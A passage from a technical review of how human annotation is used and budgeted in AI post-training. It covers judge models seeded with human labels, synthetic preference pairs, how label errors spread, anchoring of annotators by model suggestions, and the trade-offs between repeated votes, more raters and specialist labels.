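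Fine-tuning on human labels also worked well at Apple. In *Scaling Search Relevance*, Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues (2026) wanted to label how well App Store apps match a search. They tested models against held-out human judgements using the F1 score (which combines precision and recall). A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human labels scored 0.80, while a 30-billion-parameter model given only a few labelled examples in its prompt scored 0.38.

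The smaller model then generated millions of labels for training the search ranking. In a worldwide test with real users, the share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24%, with the largest gains for rare searches. But relevance hardly changed on a separate set of human judgements. Apple doesn't report how many human labels it used.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) got better results by putting human labels in the prompt. Its 599 annotators compared pairs of actions that an AI agent might take, such as two drafts of an email. They marked whether each action leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, and explained their choice. Models wrote all the scenarios and responses.

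Tamber and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three small agents on 1,150 of the prompts. In one version, the judge was an untrained copy of the agent, which was given human annotations of two older responses to the prompt. In the other, they trained the judge on the annotations beforehand and didn't provide them again. The table averages the three agents' results on new prompts, as scored by two larger models that were also given human annotations.

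| Agent | Leaks | Omits something needed | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 48% | 17% |
| Trained judge | 37% | 61% | 23% |
| Judge with annotations in its prompt | 37% | 51% | 29% |

The untrained judge relied heavily on the annotations and made the agents worse without them. But the table doesn't fairly compare putting annotations in a prompt with training on them, because the trained judge learned only from the preferences and leak labels, while the untrained judge also saw the omission labels and written explanations.

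Human annotations in a judge's prompt can guide the scoring of any number of responses, but only to prompts that people have annotated. A judge fine-tuned on human labels can also score responses to new prompts. The Skywork pipeline falls in between because it uses examples from similar prompts. Fine-tuning seems better when one set of standards applies to everything, as in Apple's case, while annotations in the judge's prompt seem better when the right answer depends on details of the situation.

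### Synthetic pairs without new text

Researchers can also generate new pairs directly from human-labelled ones. Usually, a model writes more responses and a judge or reward model ranks them. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) creates new embeddings instead of text.

The method first takes the language model's embedding of each preferred and rejected response. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding into 16 numbers and rebuild it from them. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before rebuilding gives the embedding of a slightly different response that nobody has written. The method then pairs variants of the preferred response with variants of the rejected one and trains a small reward model on these pairs of embeddings.

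The danger is that the noise could reverse the order of a pair. Tao and colleagues prove that, with high probability:

synthetic reward gap ≥ original reward gap − a × σ√d − b × ε

Here σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of compressed values, ε is the error in rebuilding the embedding, and a and b are constants. The gaps are the ones the best possible reward model of this kind would give. If the noise and the rebuilding error together shrink a gap by at most 0.8, a pair with an original gap of 2 keeps a gap of at least 1.2. A pair with an original gap of 0.5 is only guaranteed a gap of at least −0.3, so near ties are poor seeds because their synthetic versions may be in the wrong order.

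Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset and had each reward model choose the best of 16 responses. The chosen responses scored 1.43 on average when the model was trained on the original pairs, and 2.20 when synthetic pairs made the set eight times as large. At that size, the best method that wrote new text scored 1.93 and took 3.6 hours to generate its data, compared with 0.2 hours for Tao and colleagues' method. The score also depended on the amount of noise, as expected from the formula. At four times the original size, a variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96, compared with 1.63 for a tenth as much noise and 1.51 for a hundred times as much.

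A Skywork reward model, not people, assigned the scores, so they show only that the method agrees better with that model. The synthetic embeddings also can't be used to train a language model with DPO, which needs actual text. Most importantly, they contain no new human judgement. If none of the 1,000 seed pairs involves a drug interaction, training on slight variations of them will hardly help the reward model recognise a dangerous one.

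### How errors and gaps in the seed spread

A wrong human label spreads in the same ways as a right one. In the embedding method, a mislabelled pair has a negative reward gap from the start, so most of its synthetic versions will be mislabelled too. In a pipeline like Skywork's, a model might make a million judgements, each prompted with eight examples from a pool of 100,000 human labels. Each human label would then appear in 80 prompts on average.

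Random errors in the human labels do limited damage when each prompt contains eight retrieved examples. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, about a third of the prompts contain at least one bad example, but the other seven are usually correct. Systematic errors are more dangerous because retrieval selects similar pairs. If the annotators didn't know that ibuprofen interacts with some blood-pressure tablets, all eight examples for a question about naproxen could contain the same mistake.

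The judge's wrong label then enters the training data, and a reward model trained on it may approve more labels like it. Research on AI agents that store past experience describes a similar process. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes error propagation, in which a stored mistake affects later behaviour, from error reproduction, in which the mistake also shapes a newly stored lesson. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) kept the retrieved examples the same but replaced the agent's stored actions with correct ones. This version's performance immediately diverged from that of the version that stored its own mistakes.

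Using human labels as a filter can make labeling errors harder to notice. *RightDiff* (2026) reuses Skywork's 80,000 seed pairs to train a generative reward model. A large model writes a comparison of each pair, and the pipeline discards any comparison whose verdict contradicts the existing label. *OpenRubrics* (2025) filters generated rubrics in a similar way. This removes bad reasoning when the label is right, but if the label is wrong, it removes good reasoning and keeps arguments for the wrong verdict.

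Gaps in the labels also spread to the trained models. Tamber and colleagues left omission labels out of their judge's training because annotators had marked omissions on only 17% of responses, too few to learn from reliably. The agents trained with that judge then omitted needed information 61% of the time, up from 48%, because they had learned to avoid leaks partly by saying less. The name-finding experiment in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* also suggests that omissions spread easily. Of the names the student model invented, 63% coincided with the labelling model's errors, and the share was higher for the names it missed.

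Comparing model labels with the seed labels can't reveal errors in the seed labels themselves. Skywork's pipeline used the human labels to choose the best reward model, provide examples for the judges and train one of the filters, so all three could share the same mistake. The human check of kept and reversed labels was more informative because it used new judgements, but annotators who follow the same instructions may repeat the mistake. A developer should have different annotators label part of the check, ideally without seeing the original guidelines.

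The check also has to measure what the seed left out. The two kinds of judge in the privacy experiment looked equally good on leaks alone, and the evaluation showed a difference only because it counted omissions separately. Adding more judge models is a poor substitute for such a check. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a majority vote of eight judges predicted human preferences about advertising no better than the best single judge, and worse than an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

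Skywork's annotators deliberately left some gaps in the seed set by prioritizing objective questions with little controversy and discarding pairs they couldn't decide. The judges matched the human labels 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, even with similar examples in the prompt. Before extending a seed set, a developer can compare its mix of topics with real traffic and buy more labels for underrepresented topics.

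It also helps to record which human labels appeared in the judge's prompt for each judgement. If a pharmacist later corrects one of those labels, the developer can rerun only the 80 or so judgements that used it, rather than all one million, and then retrain the reward model on the corrected labels.

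## Helping annotators without steering their answers

An error in one human label can spread to many model labels, so developers often give annotators help, usually from a model. But if a pharmacist comparing two answers about ibuprofen can already see a judge model's verdict, their label may partly repeat it, which makes the label less useful for finding the judge's mistakes.

| Kind of help | Example | How it can help | How it can steer |
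|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested label | "Answer A is better" | Confirming may be quicker than deciding, and the label may catch a slip | The annotator accepts a plausible wrong label |
| Explanation or critique | "B never asks which tablets the user takes" | It points out a problem the annotator missed | It argues well for a problem that isn't there |
| Evidence and tools | A search engine, a quotation from a drug reference, a way to run code | The annotator can check what they don't know | The model chooses which quotations to show |
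| Guidance on the example | "Check for drug interactions before judging tone" | It reminds the annotator what matters here | Whoever writes it decides what counts |

### Suggested labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines and community support, choosing from 20 themes. One group worked without suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text credited to AI, or as highlighted options in the form.

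The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did about as well on simple check questions as those without.

The labels themselves changed a great deal. The last two rows of the table are for plain-text suggestions.

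| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes that the majority labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

Crediting the suggestions to AI made little difference. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, that model's F1 score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

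GPT-4 may have found themes that people working alone overlooked. The experiment can't show whether it did, because the themes are matters of judgement and there were no independent reference labels. But GPT-4 agreed more with Llama than with the unassisted annotators (F1 of 0.62 against 0.47), so the two models may share a way of labelling themes that people don't. A developer who wants to know how people read these conversations needs the unassisted labels.

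Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring, where it is clearer when a suggestion is wrong. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors who saw only that label answered 66% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 76% for crowdworkers. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on those questions.

### Why agreement with a filled-in label is weak evidence

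Suppose a judge model is right on 80% of pairs and a pharmacist working alone is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. If both choose the same answer, the chance that it is correct is:

0.80 × 0.85 / (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15) = 0.96

Now suppose the pharmacist sees the judge's label first and, 60% of the time, accepts it without checking. They will accept 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.85, or 94%, of the correct labels and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.15, or 66%, of the wrong ones.

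| | Pharmacist works alone | Pharmacist sees the label first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge model | 71% | 88% |
| Chance that an agreed label is right | 96% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the pharmacist's labels | 85% | 82% |

When reviewers see the judge's label first, agreement rises but accuracy falls. Adding more reviewers also helps less. If three pharmacists all agree with the judge, the label is 99.9% likely to be right if they worked alone, but only 92% likely if they saw the label first. The second figure would be lower if the same persuasive labels fooled all three.

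Existing labels can also anchor a model reviewer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had GPT-4.1 re-evaluate 222 marketing messages that an older model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of the errors when the old label was hidden and 11% when it was shown.

Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The figures were presented as AI output, but the researchers had chosen them by hand and planted known errors. Annotators caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the annotation rules, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

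Everyone in the experiment saw a suggested figure, so some of those misses may have happened because the rules were difficult, rather than because annotators trusted AI. The annotators also rejected some correct figures. Recognizing one of these as correct took specialist knowledge, and only 21% accepted it.

Requiring annotators to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure had a modest effect. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% without the requirement. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of annotators made no clear difference. Annotators who had expressed more negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors.

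### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separated the parts of a model's help more carefully. They asked crowdworkers whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Their assistant, a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels.

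The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence, the kind that a deferral rule would send to people. The assistant was right on 60.5% of them. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output or none of it.

| What annotators saw | Accuracy on all 280 | Where the assistant was right | Where it was wrong | Share of annotators' errors that fell where the assistant was also wrong |
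|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 47% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 53% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 72% |

The 45% and the last column can be calculated from the study's other figures. Adding reasoning and verdicts made annotators much more accurate when the assistant was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. These annotators made slightly fewer errors overall than people with no help, but far more of their errors matched the assistant's. For training data, the small drop in errors doesn't make up for this, because a student model learns systematic errors more easily than scattered ones.

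Search results with quotations were the only form of help that raised accuracy where the assistant was right without lowering it where the assistant was wrong. Annotators given search results alone were 68.7% accurate, barely better than those with no help, so most of the gain seems to have come from the selection of quotations. Annotators given both were significantly more accurate than those with no help, but this was the only statistically significant gain among nine kinds of help, and the lead over the version with reasoning and verdicts was not significant.

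Another way to avoid a single default answer is to show two. *Double Triangle Annotation*, a method for extracting information from historical documents, gives human reviewers two conflicting model outputs for this reason. Jain and colleagues similarly showed people one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This caused no over-reliance, but accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of all the groups. The two arguments together were twice as long as the text in the next longest version, so people may have ignored them.

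In a follow-up, the team used the assistant's labels where it was confident and, for the remaining sentences, majority votes from people who were shown quotations. Accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the assistant alone. Part of that gain may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% with unassisted annotators. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing people the assistant's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help.

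Developers should keep testing the help they give annotators as the annotators improve. Paying for accuracy is no substitute for this testing, since a bonus equal to an hour's pay neither raised overall accuracy nor reduced over-reliance on the help.

### Critiques of code

OpenAI researchers McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied a more forceful kind of help in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Many of the test cases had known bugs, because contractors had inserted subtle ones and described each.

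Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed code either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which were already in the response box. Reviewing alone took about 50 minutes per example. With CriticGPT's comments, contractors wrote more comprehensive reviews. They often deleted comments but less often added them. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT produced but more than people produced alone. The contractors apparently helped mainly by removing false alarms.

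The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that one annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the example with the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. Some of the difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and some may come from critiques persuading contractors. The study doesn't separate these effects from the real faults that annotators would otherwise have missed.

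McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training on the assisted labels improves a model. They warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into labels, a pattern that later appeared in the DeepMind results.

A critique is safest when annotators can easily check it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. A comment that quotes a line of code and names an input that breaks it is easy to check. A comment that an answer about ibuprofen "lacks clinical nuance" is harder, because a pharmacist would have to assess the whole answer to know whether the comment is fair.

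### Guidance and tools at Skywork

The strongest evidence that helping annotators can improve training data comes from the Skywork reward-model project. Liu and colleagues had people filter preference pairs in three ways and trained a reward model on each resulting dataset.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
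| The same, plus guidance on each example | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The guidance was the description that language models had written of each pair at the start of the project. When people checked 500 examples, they found the task type right in 96% and the objectivity rating right in 87%. They rated the advice on how to judge the responses 4.0 out of 5 on average.

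The same annotators worked under all three conditions, so each condition used a different subset of pairs to stop them remembering earlier ones. The subsets had a similar mix of task types, objectivity and controversy. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three subsets differed by at most 0.6 points. Plain annotation's gain of 0.4 points is smaller than that difference, and the further 0.7 from guidance is barely larger. Only the last step's gain, 2.1 points, is much larger.

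In that step, annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and check code by having a model run it. Running code is especially valuable because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. But annotators could also consult leading language models, and in Skywork's wider protocol, models marked responses to objective questions as correct or incorrect in advance. Annotators still read those responses, but with a suggested label already attached.

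Some of the improvement could therefore come from annotators moving towards the models' views. Most tests of reward models use synthetic or automatically generated labels, so this shift may raise scores. Liu and colleagues also report that people without model assistance matched the project's human labels on 81% of objective pairs, compared with 87% for models and people together. But annotators had used these same tools to make the reference labels, so the comparison favours assisted work. A fairer test would have given one group only search and code execution, with no model opinions.

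### Asking for a judgement first

The simplest safeguard is to record the annotator's answer before showing the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, did this to avoid anchoring, where the first answer a person sees sways their own. An expert then reviewed cases where people and the model disagreed, so the project kept the independent labels and still benefited from the model's suggestions. Sometimes the model had detected a clue that annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

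*RITE* (2026), a test of how shopping agents cope with faulty tools, locked people's labels before showing them the automatic ones. In 87 of 100 cases, the majority of three annotators matched the automatic label on whether the agent had noticed a fault. After seeing the automatic labels and the reasons for them, individual participants agreed with 89% of the labels. Only the first figure is independent evidence that the automatic labels are accurate, because those annotators had not yet seen them.

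People who commit to an answer first may still defer to the model afterwards. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, techniques that make people think before accepting advice reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do. But three such techniques failed in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Even when people defer to the model, their locked first answer is still a usable human label.

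For a preference pair, a developer could put this into practice as follows:

1. Show the conversation, the two responses and any guidance, and provide a search engine or a way to run code. The guidance shouldn't hint at which response is better.
2. Record the annotator's label and lock it.
3. If the judge model disagrees, show its label with quotations or test results, and ask for a final label and a reason.
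4. Keep both labels. Use the first to measure the judge's accuracy and the final one for training.

The judge has to be measured against the annotator's first label, because a second look only at disagreements can raise agreement but never lower it. With the 71% agreement in the earlier example, 29% of pairs would need a second look. If each second look takes one minute and the original comparison took six, annotation time rises by about 5%.

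The developer can test any further help by withholding it on a random share of examples with carefully checked labels. The results should be reported separately for examples where the model is right and where it is wrong, because a single average can hide a loss of accuracy on the second group. In the DeepMind experiment, showing annotators the model's reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the model was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, this help would raise average accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 53% of the time. Many judge models would exceed that threshold while still leading annotators to repeat their mistakes.

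Asking annotators which help they prefer is a less reliable way to choose it than measuring how it affects their answers. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans for writing tasks. Help that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most without adding mental effort, but participants thought a "what if" version was more helpful.

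## How many people to ask about each example, and whom

A second annotator can catch the first one's mistake, but the same money would buy a label on a new example. Many projects collect three to five labels per example and keep the majority vote. Whether this is worth the cost depends on how often annotators are wrong, how much a new example costs, and whether annotators disagree because some of them made mistakes or because they want different things.

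### A second opinion or a new example

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the usual formula for a majority vote. If each annotator is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.512 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five annotators, this rises to 94.2%.

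Under the (1 − 2e)² rule, a label with 20% random errors is worth 0.36 of a clean one, so three single labels on new examples are worth 1.08. One example with three votes is worth only 0.63. New examples are therefore the better purchase if they cost nothing to obtain. If obtaining an example costs u times as much as a label, three votes are better value when:

0.63 / (u + 3) > 0.36 / (u + 1), or u > 1.7

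| Accuracy of each annotator | Accuracy of three votes | Worth of three single labels | Worth of one example with three votes | Three votes win if an example costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 1.92 | 0.89 | 4.1 labels |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1.08 | 0.63 | 1.7 labels |
| 70% | 78.4% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.0 label |
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.7 labels |

For an ordinary preference pair, a model writes both responses for less than a cent, so one label per pair is usually best. But suppose a pharmacist has to write each prompt for $15, and a comparison costs $5. The equivalent of one clean label then costs $56 with one label per pair and $48 with three.

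Experiments with small classifiers support repeated labelling more than the rule does. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) simulated annotators who made random errors on eight public datasets. On a mushroom dataset, with 60% accurate annotators, decision trees learned better from ten votes per example than from single labels, even when new examples were free. With 80% accurate annotators, labelling new examples worked better. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) also found that relabelling mattered more as noise was added to images of handwritten digits.

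Decision trees fit noise easily, which may explain why they benefit so much from cleaner labels. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites evidence that, with realistic label errors, fine-tuned language models learn more from single labels on new examples than from repeated labels on the same ones. For post-training, the rule is therefore probably a better guide than the decision-tree results.

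### Asking again only where it helps

A developer usually doesn't need to buy all three votes, because a third can't change the majority if the first two annotators agree. Two annotators who are each 80% accurate agree 68% of the time, so asking a third person only to break ties takes an average of 2.32 labels per example and still gives 89.6% accuracy. A majority vote then becomes better value than a single label once the example itself costs about 0.8 times as much as a label, rather than 1.7 times.

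*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) carries this idea further by collecting labels for an image only until confidence reaches a chosen level. In its simulations with a budget of 15,000 labels, this covered about 50% more images when the annotators were accurate and about 23% more when they were less reliable.

Ipeirotis and colleagues show that always asking about the example with the most evenly split votes wastes labels. If annotators are 60% accurate, an example with 600 votes for one answer and 400 for the other still looks badly split, although the right answer is no longer in doubt. An example with three matching votes never gets another label, even if all three were wrong.

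Ipeirotis and colleagues instead estimate the chance that the majority is wrong, starting from the assumption that every level of support for an answer is equally likely:

| Votes | Share for the majority | Estimated chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 31% |
| 3 to 0 | 100% | 6% |
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 2% |
| 600 to 400 | 60% | Almost 0% |

Buying further labels where this chance was highest improved label quality much faster than giving every example the same number.

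All these calculations assume that annotators make independent mistakes. If every annotator gets the same 20% of pairs wrong, the majority vote of three, or of 300, is still only 80% accurate.

### Dividing a test budget between items and raters

When the aim is to find the better of two binary classifiers, it is usually best to collect only one label per test example. Dorner and Hardt prove that this gives the best chance of picking the right classifier when the budget is large enough. They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception for smaller budgets. Developers still often collect more labels per test example than per training example, because a wrong test label seems worse than a wrong training label.

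Suppose one judge model is 5 percentage points more accurate than another, the two disagree on 20% of pairs, and the developer can buy 3,000 labels from annotators who are 80% accurate.

| Design | Expected measured gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs with one label | 3.0 points | 0.8 points | 3.7 |
| 1,000 pairs with three votes | 4.0 points | 1.4 points | 2.8 |

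Three votes per example give a more accurate estimate of the gap on average, but the smaller sample makes that estimate much less certain. Dorner and Hardt note that the result can fail if unlabelled examples are expensive or if annotators' mistakes favour the worse classifier. Annotators who see one judge's verdicts before answering could easily make such mistakes.

The theorem is about which judge is better, but a developer may also need to know how accurate a judge is. Against single labels from 80% accurate annotators, a judge that is right 90% of the time would score only 74%, because it is marked wrong when it is right and the annotator is not. Using the majority of three votes as the label would raise the score to 82%, and using five would raise it to 85%. The developer could instead keep single labels and correct the score, but that requires a good estimate of the annotators' error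 rate.

Dorner and Hardt also assume that every item has one right label. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) consider tasks where people's disagreement is part of the answer, such as judging whether a comment is offensive. They simulated data based on five real datasets and compared two models with human ratings. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to distinguish the models on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

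Those simulations treated the ratings of different items as independent, although in practice the same people rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling real annotators along with their ratings. It compares two simulated models, one that matches the human raters and one with 30% of its responses changed at random. The table shows the smallest budget that reliably distinguished the two under each of two scoring methods.

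| Dataset | What the score compares | Ratings needed | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations, rated for safety | Most common label | 5,000 | 40 |
| Chatbot conversations, rated for safety | Full split of labels | 1,000 | 100 |
| Social media comments, rated for toxicity | Most common label | 2,500 | 1 |
| Social media comments, rated for toxicity | Full split of labels | 1,000 | 20 |

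The original annotators had rated the social media comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the budget for the most common label from 500 ratings to 2,500. Comparing full splits took fewer ratings but more raters per item.

These budgets are a poor basis for planning a real test. A model with 30% of its responses scrambled is easy to detect, and 1,000 ratings at 100 per item cover only ten conversations. The simulated models also gave as many responses to each item as the human raters did, so some of the benefit of more raters may have come from the extra model responses.

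The number of annotators matters even when each item gets only one rating. Suppose annotators differ in how often they favour one model over another, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With four annotators, the average has a standard error of 5 points from this variation alone, however many items they rate. With 100 annotators, that falls to 1 point. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found the same limit with language models as judges. Below a certain number of judges, no number of test items could give the required precision, and the best use of a larger budget was to add judges as well as items.

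Some projects need a dependable score for every item, for example to rank individual responses. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by language models, gives a formula for the number of raters:

k = 3 × (1 − ρ) / ρ, rounded up

Here ρ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing, and the 3 comes from a target reliability of 0.75. In an earlier collection of drawings, ρ was 0.39 for creativity, which would require five raters. PainterBench estimated ρ from a pilot with 30 drawings, used the cautious end of the estimate, and chose 12 raters.

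### Error and real disagreement

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) divide disagreement between annotators into noise and signal, and argue that developers should reduce the noise and keep the signal. If two pharmacists disagree about whether ibuprofen is safe with a certain tablet, their disagreement is noise, because they can look it up. Disagreement between users about whether an answer sounds cold is signal, because they want different things and a majority vote would hide that. Kraus and Kroll also sort tasks by how much of each kind to expect.

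Counting the times a name appears in a document has one right answer, so if annotators disagree, at least one is wrong. Deciding what an image shows has clear rules but some ambiguous cases. Deciding whether a remark is sexist depends on the annotator's experience and beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll would record the whole range of answers.

Forcing agreement on the last kind of task can make the labels useless. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers whose rules for classifying television violence were so strict that *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators agreed on labels that few viewers would have accepted.

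A pilot can show where the disagreement comes from before the developer spends the main budget:

| Cause | What the pilot shows | What to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or fatigue | The same person answers differently the second time | Shorter tasks, or another vote |
| Unclear instructions | People give different readings of the same rule | An hour of rewriting, then new labels |
| Missing expertise | Specialists agree with each other but not with generalists | Specialists for those examples |
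| Differing values | People stand by their answers after discussion | More people from the groups the model will serve |

Kraus and Kroll tested their advice on two classifiers meant to block controversial questions to a workplace assistant. The classifiers disagreed on 1,011 of 7,795 questions, nearly always because the second was stricter. Kraus and Kroll took 50 questions that only the stricter classifier had flagged and asked 80 people whether each needed a subjective or value-based answer. They chose people who resembled the assistant's users, with a degree and fluent English. Each person saw ten questions, so each question got about 16 answers. In total, they paid participants around $340.

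Most answers leaned towards yes, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter classifier. The answers don't fully support that choice, because people can think a question calls for an opinion and still want the assistant to answer it. Agreement among participants was also low, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants could have had different values or been unclear about what "subjective" meant, and the score doesn't show which.

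When disagreement is real, training can use the split instead of the majority. If two of three people prefer response A, the usual loss becomes:

loss = −(2/3) ln P(A preferred) − (1/3) ln P(B preferred)

Keeping a 2-to-1 split as the label teaches the reward model to predict 67% instead of certainty. Ipeirotis and colleagues found that keeping the split improved on majority votes when annotators were 60% accurate, but not when they were 80% accurate. Three votes are also very weak evidence of what a population prefers. After a 2-to-1 vote, the true share who prefer the winning response could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%, and measuring it to within 10 points takes around 100 people. A developer who wants to know how users divide on a question of tone should therefore ask many people about a few well-chosen pairs.

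### Annotator reliability and expertise

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative in 1979 that estimates each annotator's accuracy without any known answers:

1. Start with the majority label for every example.
2. Estimate how often each annotator matches those labels, separately for each kind of label.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.
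4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

If there are two equally common labels and annotators make errors independently, an annotator who is equally accurate on both labels should get a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is their accuracy. The weight is 1.39 at 80% accuracy and 2.94 at 95%, so a 95% accurate specialist should outvote two 80% accurate generalists but not three. Later versions also estimate how difficult each example is, so that annotators who get harder examples don't look less accurate than they are.

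A simple majority vote that mixes good and bad annotators can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. By the formula from Sheng and colleagues, the majority of three annotators with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% is right 90.2% of the time, barely more often than the best of them. If their accuracies are 65%, 80% and 95%, the majority is right 91% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask only the third.

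How much a specialist is worth depends on what else the money could buy. If a clinician who is 95% accurate charges $180 an hour, a generalist charges $50, and each spends six minutes per comparison, the clinician's label costs $18 and the generalist's costs $5.

| Purpose | Generalists' accuracy | Cost with generalists | Cost with the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label that is about 95% certain | 80% | $25 for five votes | $18 |
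| Training data, per clean-label equivalent | 80% | $14 | $22 |
| Training data, per clean-label equivalent | 60% | $125 | $22 |

If generalists are right 80% of the time and their errors are random, they are a better source of training data than a clinician. The clinician is far cheaper on questions about drug interactions, where generalists might be right only 60% of the time. If generalists share a misconception and are right less than half the time, adding more votes makes the label worse. A developer should measure generalists' accuracy on each topic and send the clinician only the topics where they do badly.

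A few labels from specialists can also make many labels from general annotators more useful. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) describes a model that learns from examples with both a noisy and a cleaner label. The model uses information about the annotators to predict corrections, which are then applied to the rest of the data. *Efficient model performance evaluation using a combination of expert and crowd-sourced labels* presents a statistical model that combines expert and crowd labels to estimate a model's performance. Its estimates are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and less variable than those from expert labels alone.

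Reliability estimates can do harm when annotators hold different values. If one annotator in ten comes from a community that finds a certain joke insulting, that person will often contradict the consensus, so the method will reduce their weight and largely discard the minority views the developer paid to collect.

### Spending more on people the model misjudges

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start from the opposite concern. They assume that a model labels most comparisons by predicting what each person would prefer from a short profile. The model predicts some people well and others badly, so the developer has to decide whose real preferences to buy. They score how well the training labels represent person i as:

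U(i) = 1 − average squared error of the labels for that person

If the model gives a response a 90% chance of being preferred and the person prefers the other one, the squared error is 0.81. A human label reduces it to zero. The scores of all the people then combine into one measure of welfare:

welfare = sum of w(i) × (U(i) + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

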